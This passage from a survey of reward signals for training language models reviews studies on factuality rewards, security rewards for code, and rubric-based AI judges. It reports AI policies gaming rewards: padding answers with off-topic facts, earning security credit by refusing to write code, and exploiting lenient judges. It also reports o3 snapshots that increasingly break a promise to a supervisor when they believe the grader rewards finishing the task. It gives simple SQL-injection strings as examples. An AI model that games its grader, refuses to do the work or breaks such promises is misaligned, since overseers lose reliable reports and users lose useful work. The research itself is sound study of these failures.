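| No training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH's precision is high because it answered biography requests in about three words. The only other significant gain came from the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which raised F1 on biographies by 0.017 after irrelevant claims were removed.

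The rewards often encouraged something other than accuracy. FAITH's training favoured shorter answers. On open-ended requests, KnowRL's model never produced the format its reward required, so most of that reward carried no information. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own.

The problem with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward was off-topic facts. A model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. This example comes from a run without the relevance term, but in a second run with the full reward, scores still rose with the number of off-topic facts, which appeared in 36% of that run's biographies. Training may not have introduced them, since they were at least as common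 with the other methods that wrote long answers. The experiment shows that the reward favors padding, but it is weaker evidence that the policy learned to pad.

Amatya and colleagues also tested this method least faithfully. They ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points in their run, compared with 21 in the original. They say this result bounds what a tenth of the training can achieve, not what the method can achieve. The large drop on TruthfulQA was already present after the preliminary imitation stage, so the reward did not cause it. Two other groups (Chen, Asai and colleagues; Luo and colleagues) obtained sizeable gains from VeriScore rewards on at least some models. The null result is therefore much stronger evidence against short, low-compute versions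 of these methods than against the full ones.

Other limits apply to all five methods. The researchers trained each method only once on the common model, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also had to use substitutes for unreleased data and reward models, and only one of the five original teams had answered their questions.

The researchers' tests of their measurements may stay useful for longer than their ranking of the methods. Using the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the order of the methods. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A policy trained on these verdicts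 would often lose reward for claims that the evidence supports, which would further encourage it to make fewer claims.

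## 2025 to 2026: vulnerability detectors, exploit tests and proofs as signals for code

An automatic fact-checker can only be as accurate as the model that reads its evidence. With code, developers can also scan, run or attack the program to check it. ProSec and DiSCo used static analysers to prepare preference pairs before training. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates thousands of new programs during training, so checks must also be fast and use little compute.

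### Four ways to check the login function

A static analyser with a rule against pasting variables into database queries would flag the login function from the first section. One that traces data from a web request to the database might miss it, because the function doesn't show where the username comes from. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented checks for Python, while the CWE catalogue lists 943 weaknesses. CodeGuru confirmed a weakness in only 24% of about 8,000 pieces of Python code from just before a security fix. Some of these pieces may not have contained the flaw, but CodeGuru probably missed many that did.

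Analysers can run during training. They are slow to start, so Liu and colleagues submitted many programs at once, as if they were files in one project, and analysed thousands in under a minute.

A trained detector is a language model that acts as an AI judge, deciding only whether code is vulnerable. It can handle fragments that don't compile and weaknesses that no rule covers. It would very likely recognise the unsafe login query because that is a textbook case. A small detector is fast enough to use during training, but its verdict doesn't prove that code is safe or unsafe.

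An exploit test attacks the running program, for example by entering `alice' --` with a wrong password. If the login function returns `True`, the test has proved that the function is vulnerable. If it returns `False`, this attack has failed, but others may still work. For example, a policy could pass the test by writing code that deletes every `--` from the username, but `alice' OR '1'='2` would still let an attacker in. It could also pass by writing a function that returns `False` to everyone, so the tester needs ordinary tests as well. In *SoK*, a review of secure code generation that includes its own experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend exploit tests as a training signal, but warn that they require substantial resources for whole applications and must be adapted to each web framework.

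A formal proof covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But it is hard to state exactly what the program must do and then write the proof, which used to take experts years. So far, developers have mostly trained on signals that are easier to obtain.

### When a refusal counts as secure code

A security check gives a useful reward only if the policy sometimes fails it. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model on programming-contest problems and based 40% of the reward on the findings of the static analyser Bandit. In a pilot test with 20 problems, Bandit flagged no programs from any of the four versions they compared, so every program received the full 0.4 for security, although only one version passed any tests. Contest problems seldom involve databases, files or passwords, so they give a model few chances to write insecure code.

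Liu and colleagues avoided this by starting from code with known weaknesses. A model turned each piece into a request likely to produce similar code, such as a request for a function that runs a shell command. They also collected malicious requests and trained their policy, PurpCode, to refuse them.

The policy first imitated answers that reasoned about the relevant security rules. For a request to load a file in YAML, a common format for settings, the answer should note that `yaml.load` can be unsafe and use `yaml.safe_load` instead. In the online reinforcement learning that followed, CodeGuru checked for insecure code, unit tests checked whether ordinary programs worked, and an AI judge checked for help with attacks and for needless refusals. An answer earned 1 if it passed every check that applied to it and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to exploit this reward by answering without code,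 which always counted as secure.

Liu and colleagues responded by giving the full reward on secure-coding tasks only to answers that contained code, and 0.8 to refusals. They didn't lower the reward for refusals to zero because some requests deserve a refusal, and refusing is better than writing insecure code. But 0.8 is high enough that, by Bottman and Oblomkov's condition, training favours writing code only where the policy's code passes more than 80% of the time. If it passes 60% of the time, writing code gets an average reward of 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 for refusing.

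Other tasks discourage refusals, since a refusal earns no reward on an ordinary programming problem. Liu and colleagues report that training made needless refusals less common overall. But in one of their examples, a user asks for a Python function that sends an email, adds that it should ignore security, and gets no code. A secure function would probably have been more useful.

### SecCoderX: a detector sets the reward

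Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, considered static analysers too slow and too narrow for this kind of training. (PurpCode's batches partly overcome the speed problem, at least for Python.) Their method, SecCoderX, uses existing vulnerability-detection datasets. A typical entry contains vulnerable code, the repaired version and a CWE number, but no request that would lead a model to write such code.

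Gemini 2.5 Pro read the vulnerable code, proposed five or ten projects that might need something similar, and wrote a programming task for each. It was instructed not to hint at the weakness. For example, it turned server code for setting a default directory into tasks about storing build results, deploying an application and finding plug-ins for music software. The final set had about 24,000 tasks in five programming languages and covered 24 CWE categories.

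The detector was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It was first trained to imitate GPT-4.1's written analyses of labelled code, then trained on more examples with a reward for each correct verdict. During policy training, it also received the CWE category for which Gemini had designed the task, which identified the type of vulnerability to look for.

Since empty code would always pass, Wu and colleagues also compared each answer with the one the model had given before training. The reward is

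$$r = f + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer has the right format, and $v$ is 2 if the detector considers the code safe and 0 otherwise. The length term $\ell$ is 1 for code between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 for code 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for anything outside those limits. The last quantity, $a$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original's syntactic structure the new code keeps, ignoring names.

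Suppose the model's original answer was the unsafe login function. In the table, the repair is assumed to keep 80% of that function's structure and the two-line function to keep 10%.

| New answer | Detector's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe function, unchanged | Unsafe | 2 |
| Unsafe function, unchanged | Safe (wrong) | 8 |
| Query repaired with question marks | Safe | 7.6 |
| Query repaired with question marks | Unsafe (wrong) | 2 |
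| Two lines that always return `False` | Safe | −3.4 |

The formula penalizes the two-line function, as intended, but it also gives the highest reward to unchanged code that the detector fails to flag. Calculating the reward doesn't involve running the program, so a repaired function that looked up users in a table that doesn't exist would get the same reward as a working one with the same length and structure.

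### Security gains that cost working code

Wu and colleagues measured security and function on the same tasks. Their main measure, the effective safety rate, is an average in which insecure answers score 0 and secure ones score from 0 to 1 for how well they work. These are the percentages for three models, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Training | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
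|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| ProSec | 11.6 | 13.1 | 20.5 |
| SafeCoder | 17.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| SecCoderX | 21.9 | 31.9 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX raised the rate by 10% to 12% of its starting value, or 2 to 3.5 percentage points. ProSec and SafeCoder lowered it by 14% to 54%.

The figures for ProSec show how separate tests can hide such a loss. With CodeLlama, it raised the share of secure answers on CyberSecEval, a set of security-sensitive tasks, from 64% to 77%. On ordinary programming problems from HumanEval+, the model solved 26% at the first attempt both before and after. But its average score for function on the security tasks fell from 36% to 14%. (The comparison is less fair for the larger Qwen model, because Wu and colleagues trained it on ProSec pairs made for CodeLlama, whereas ProSec is supposed to learn from a model's own mistakes.)

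The evidence for SecCoderX's gain is weaker than that for these losses. Most of the gain comes from CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked. The other benchmark, CWEval, runs functional and security tests on 119 small tasks. The larger Qwen model's effective safety rate on CWEval rose from 32.9% to 34.3%, or about two tasks, and CodeLlama's fell slightly.

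Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's grades by hand and agreed with most of them. But the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's own programs 95% for function, while the same model scored only 35% on CWEval. GPT-4.1's programs scored 88% with the judge and 74% on CWEval. The tasks differ, and Gemini may have lost points on CWEval for a trivial reason such as formatting, but self-preference would also produce this pattern.

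### What a noisy detector teaches

On four sets of labelled code, the detector averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. Wu and colleagues don't state how many of the samples were safe, but the sets come largely from pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, so it is reasonable to assume about half were.

In a set of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe programs, a detector with 81% recall flags 81 of the vulnerable ones. If those make up 59% of everything it flags, it also flags about 56 of the safe ones. The estimated share of safe programs flagged varies a great deal between datasets. On R2Vul, which the detector was trained on (though not on the test samples), it flags about 27% of safe programs and 71% of vulnerable ones. On PrimeVul, which contains C and C++ code from real projects, it flags about 80% of safe programs and 81% of vulnerable ones, so a flag there gives almost no information about whether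 a program is vulnerable.

The detector's average F1 score was 67.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3%, and Wu and colleagues took this to confirm that the signal was reliable. But on a balanced set, a detector that flagged every program as vulnerable would have an F1 score of 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

A policy can still learn from such a detector. At these error rates, the average reward is about 4.5 for repairing the login function and about 3.1 for leaving it alone. With a perfect detector, the rewards would be 7.6 and 2, so roughly a quarter of the difference remains. Removing the detector's reward from training lowered the share of secure answers from 54.0% to 48.1%, close to the 47.6% before any training, so the reward did have an effect.

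As with other AI labels, consistent errors do more harm than random ones. A vulnerable program is hard to tell from its repaired version because both contain the same risky-looking surrounding code, and a detector that reacts to that code teaches the policy to avoid it. Wu and colleagues show their policy's progress with a C function that adds a slash to a piece of text. The original reserved enough memory and then copied the text with `strcpy`, a function widely considered risky. It was unsafe only if another part of the program lengthened the text between those two steps. The trained policy replaced `strcpy`, which is good practice, but the example shows a change of habit more than the removal of a likely attack.

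The detector can also give a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, it rightly calls some C++ code vulnerable and explains that the program writes to memory before checking a batch number, but in the printed code the check comes first. A likelier flaw is that the code doesn't reject negative batch numbers. The detector's practice stage based rewards only on the verdict, so it did not discourage false explanations.

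Naming the expected weakness helped the detector, whose F1 score fell from 67.9% to 64.0% without it. But the login function has two weaknesses, the injectable query and the fast, unsalted hash. If Gemini had designed the task for SQL injection, the detector would be told to look for that. Its instructions also cover other weaknesses, but it probably learned to overlook them, because its training labels counted a program as safe if its developers had fixed one flaw, even if it had another. If the detector did flag the weak hashing, the policy would receive the same verdict, "vulnerable", even after it had secured the query.

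The terms for length and structure limit the damage from bad verdicts by keeping the policy close to code it already wrote. This has a drawback, since removing the structure term raised the share of secure answers by 2.0 points and the effective safety rate by 0.5, although it lowered the function score by 5.6.

### Rewards for single tokens

One reward for a whole program doesn't show the policy which line earned it. DiSCo had restricted the loss for preference pairs to the tokens that differed. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, used a related idea in online reinforcement learning. In their method, SRCode, a teacher model reads each program, marks the tokens that implement a security measure and decides whether the program contains a weakness. Token $t_j$ then receives

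$$r_j = r_{\text{orig},j} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t_j \in T] - \frac{g}{L}$$

where $r_{\text{orig},j}$ comes from an ordinary reward model, $T$ is the set of marked tokens, $\alpha$ is a fixed bonus and $L$ is the number of tokens in the program. The penalty $g$ grows with the number and severity of the weaknesses.

In a repaired login function, each question mark in the query would receive the bonus. The penalty is less precise because it is spread evenly over every token. If the unsafe version had 200 tokens and a penalty of 2, each token would lose 0.01, including those in the harmless `import` lines. The bonus also has no upper limit, so a program with more defensive code gets a higher reward, much as rewarding each supported claim favours padding. Quan and colleagues found no drop in performance on ordinary programming problems, but those tests wouldn't reveal needless checks in code that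 works.

With SRCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 38.5% of the C and C++ tasks in CWEval with working, secure code, up from 28.9%. The percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, which would make the gain about five tasks. DiSCo's data lowered the model's result on these tasks to 23.1%, and SafeCoder's data lowered it to 19.2%, although both raised its score on CodeLMSec, which only counts how many answers are secure. Quan and colleagues found the same trade-off as Wu and colleagues.

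Without the token rewards, SRCode's result fell to 30.8%, below the 32.7% it reached with no reinforcement learning. That version had only the general reward model and no explicit security objective, so the experiment removed both the security signal and its placement on single tokens. It therefore cannot show whether the placement itself matters. A better test would apply the teacher's verdict to the whole program as one reward. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's security knowledge limits what the policy can learn about security.

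### Models know the rules better than they apply them

Patir and colleagues asked whether models write insecure code because they don't know how to write secure code. They turned 456 rules from two standard catalogues of secure coding, OWASP and CERT, into 6,382 questions. These typically cover what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous or whether it applies to a given situation. The four models they tested scored between 86% and 97% on average, depending on the catalogue. The models did worst on questions about why breaking the low-level C and C++ rules causes a vulnerability.

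They then had models write code for CWEval and BaxBench, whose 392 tasks each require writing the server side of a complete web application. Each benchmark runs functional tests and exploits against the code. In the table, "working" means the code passed the functional tests, and "both" means it also withstood the exploits.

| Model and method | CWEval, working | CWEval, both | BaxBench, working | BaxBench, both |
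|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Prompt asks for secure code | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Criticises and revises its code | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| SafeCoder training | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| PurpCode training | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| Prompt asks for secure code | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
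| Criticises and revises its code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| Works as an agent with files and a shell | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

PurpCode training made the Qwen model worse on CWEval, mainly because fewer of its programs worked. Patir and colleagues write that the trained model did worse on both benchmarks, but in their results it scored slightly higher on BaxBench, at 4.6% against 3.8%. They warn that this kind of training can confuse refusing with coding securely, though they don't report how many failures were refusals.

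Self-criticism also broke many programs. After GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini revised its own code, far fewer programs worked, although 96% of those that did were secure. In one case, the model replaced the encryption method that the task required with a more secure one, and the benchmark could no longer decrypt the result.

The largest improvement came from letting the model work as an agent. The agent could run commands and inspect files, but Patir and colleagues didn't show it the exploit results. They conclude that secure code depends partly on general skill at building software, which the agent's tools support.

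They put the average gap between knowledge and practice at 48 percentage points for CWEval and 73 for BaxBench. These gaps are hard to interpret because the two percentages being compared measure different things, and answering a quiz question is much easier than writing a web application. Individual examples are more informative. A model with SafeCoder training checked that a value for a web header was valid text, but not that it contained no line breaks, so the attack succeeded. The same model correctly handled a problem similar to the login one by passing the username and password separately from the query. Models seem to apply what they know best when a weakness has one standard fix.

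Patir and colleagues had AI judges decide whether each working program followed the rules relevant to a particular attack. In 287 cases the program followed the rules but the attack still succeeded. In 1,100 cases the program resisted the attack without following the rules, often because the web framework provided its own protection. If this AI feedback had been used to reward programs for following the rules, the reward would have been wrong in all of these cases.

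Patir and colleagues suggest letting a model see failed tests and repair its code. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tried this with static analysers on 26 tasks, including SQL injection. Four Claude models wrote programs with an average of 1.34 findings each. Repairs based on an AI reviewer's report cut that average by 42%, or by 57% when the models also saw the analysers' findings. But 15% to 22% of repairs, depending on the model and setup, introduced a new kind of finding. The same analysers helped with the repairs and graded them, and Surikov checked that the repaired programs were valid Python but not that they still worked.

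### Proofs for 123 libraries

A developer can rely on a formal proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can then try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. An AI judge offers no comparable guarantee, because its mistakes look the same as its correct verdicts.

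Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported on a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read them all, but nobody needs to if the program that checks them is reliable.

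The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test feeds data into a library at a particular entry point and checks for failures, but testing can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these tests, that the program finishes normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

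The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it also depends on how closely that model matches real machines. It covers only what the tests reach, so a library could pass and still have a flaw in a function that none of the 239 tests calls.

The proof also covers only the stated property, and not crashing is a small part of security. The login function would fail a proof of this kind because a username such as O'Brien contains a quotation mark, which makes the query invalid and stops the program with an error. A developer, or a policy in training, could prevent every crash by catching all errors and returning `False`, but `alice' --` would still open alice's account.

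A better property for the login function is that it returns `True` only if the database contains a user with exactly that name and the hash of exactly that password. The unsafe version violates this property, and the username `alice' --` is the counterexample. A proof for the repaired version would rule out every injection that could let someone in without the password, including ones nobody has invented yet. It still wouldn't expose the problem that SHA-256 is too fast for storing passwords, because the property allows a login by an attacker who steals the database and guesses the right password.

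Someone who understands what the login is meant to protect has to notice that omission. A proof greatly reduces this work, because a person reads one sentence about the function instead of the code or a million lines of argument. For large programs, the statement to be proved can become long and technical, and a person could miss a gap in it just as raters miss bugs. If proofs became a training reward, the policy couldn't be allowed to choose the property either, because it could choose one that was easy to prove.

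## 2026: what models learn when an AI judge sets the reward

For most open-ended requests, no test or proof can settle whether an answer is good, so developers still rely on AI judges to set the reward, often with a rubric. Such a reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or the criteria may omit something that matters. Suppose a rubric for the login answer asks for an explanation of how the site stores passwords and why it can't recover them. A judge that passes the answer just for mentioning hashing makes a mistake that a better judge would avoid. But if no criterion covers SQL injection, even a perfect judge will give the injectable query full marks.

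*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately in answers to medical and science questions. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

### Credit for criteria that the answer did not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Viswanathan and colleagues had trained with checklists. They used GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the judge.

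A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades never influenced training. On answers written before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it erred mostly by being too lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

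Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge newly credits it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 30%.

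| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. The medical policy still improved by the panel's grades, rising from 25% of the maximum reward to a peak of 38% before slipping to 36%. Its score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The score the weak judge gave kept rising almost to the end. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score finished at 31.6%.

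The exploitation rate may have risen partly because the policy had fewer real improvements left to make. If a judge gives false credit at a steady rate while real gains become rarer, the false share of new credit grows even if the policy learns no new ways to exploit the judge. The larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned better grades from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

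Mahmoud and colleagues had another model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required support. In the other 29%, it accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the precise one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

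The panel isn't ground truth. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which is in the range of agreement between human graders. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on the same answers, no worse than the panel. Some of the new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75, so a gap of only four to six points between two judges on ordinary answers went with a large gap in what their policies learned. Lee and colleagues had likewise found accuracy an imperfect guide to the policy that training would produce. (The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.)

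*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) needed no panel because it used a task whose true score a program can calculate. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to name the facts that determined whether an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find exactly which facts mattered.

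The researchers then trained the policy against deliberately flawed judges. One judge checked only whether the facts named in an answer were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. By the end of training, this judge's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One answer named eight facts when three had settled the decision. Training on the true score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

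One of the flawed judges was a language model, and training on its scores did no harm. Its errors seldom changed which of two answers ranked higher, and this kind of training depends on that ranking. So an inexact AI judge can still be useful, at least on a task this narrow.

### What the rubric leaves out

The strong judge greatly reduced false credit, so its medical run is a good test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the policy's answers from before and after training. The models preferred the answers from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

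The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Among 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead. Training raised the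 share of criteria met by including something from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for correctness and avoidance slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers, which take the least medical knowledge to write, improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The policy could increase its reward by writing more, as with the factuality rewards that gave credit for each supported claim. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false was no larger. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they didn't retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics.

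The preference for the untrained model also needs qualification. The judges had no question-specific rubric, but they were generally instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which would count against the trained policy. No people compared the answers. The loss was also much smaller on HealthBench's prompts, where the same policy's overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

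Still, overall quality fell in all four main runs. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The stronger judge therefore helped with both problems, but it could not deduct points for faults that were not in the rubric.

### Rubrics that demand an answer the evidence can't give

Besides leaving something out, as in those runs, a rubric can require the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 questions that press for a firm conclusion, each paired with a small set of documents that doesn't support one. An honest response explains what is missing or in conflict.

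One question asks for a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents provide no basis for a number, because they report no trials of prevention and only very weak evidence from hospital patients. Claude Sonnet reasoned that no trials meant no chance of prevention, and wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%. An answer that confidently gave 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the documents allowed no estimate scored 36.

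Every test follows the same steps:

1. A model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric. Nothing in its instructions suggests that the question might be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a fixed honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring answer against a certificate, a list of what the evidence does and doesn't allow an answer to claim.

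A rubric fails if the answer from the second step breaks the certificate's rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 questions and eleven rubric-writing models, the failure rate ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. Rubrics from three older Claude models failed most often when the documents lacked the evidence needed to answer the question, at 52% to 60%, and never failed when the documents directly contradicted the question's premise.

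These rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues ran three checkers on 45 of the hardest questions, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The share of rubrics that failed was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two checkers flagged every answer that Opus 5 had flagged, which suggests that Opus 5 was the most lenient, but nobody established which checker was right. One of the benchmark's authors had rated 40 other answers without seeing Opus 5's verdicts and agreed with it on 38. The range of 8% to 26% comes from Opus 5's checks, so it might be much higher with another checker.

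An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on the hard questions for all three models tested, including from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the researchers turned the certificates into rubrics, none of the 45 failed. This result was partly guaranteed, because the checker used the same certificates, but it shows that a rubric for such questions can reward honesty if its author knows what the evidence supports.

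The benchmark measures how well an opponent can deliberately exploit a rubric, but a policy in training isn't explicitly told to do that. Qin and colleagues ran a small test without an opponent, in which a model that never saw the rubric answered 18 of the hard questions five times each. The model never answered honestly on 5 of the questions, and on the other 13 the answer that scored highest under the rubric was always honest. Choosing by rubric produced a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% when choosing at random, so the rubrics reduced dishonesty in this test. But reinforcement learning optimizes against a rubric much harder than picking the best of five answers does, and the researchers didn't train a policy on these rubrics.

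### Whether a model learns to follow its grader

A policy can exploit a judge without having learned that the judge exists, since it may have learned only a habit that scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader property called reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, collaborated on the study.

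Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the developers, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. They did this by training it further on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated the claim as established fact. Stating the claim in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

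They made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, here list comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. Documents that merely put comprehensions in the model's mind would affect both copies alike and leave the gap near zero.

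The blog post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how the researchers checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly.

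The researchers then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew as training went on. The gap stayed nearly flat when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the leadership, so the model had become more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

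Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time in one condition, and a developer who saw only that result would have thought the model honest. An AI judge that rewards honesty could likewise make a model look honest in training without ensuring that it stays honest when it thinks nobody is grading or that the grader wants something else. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may then only correct the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

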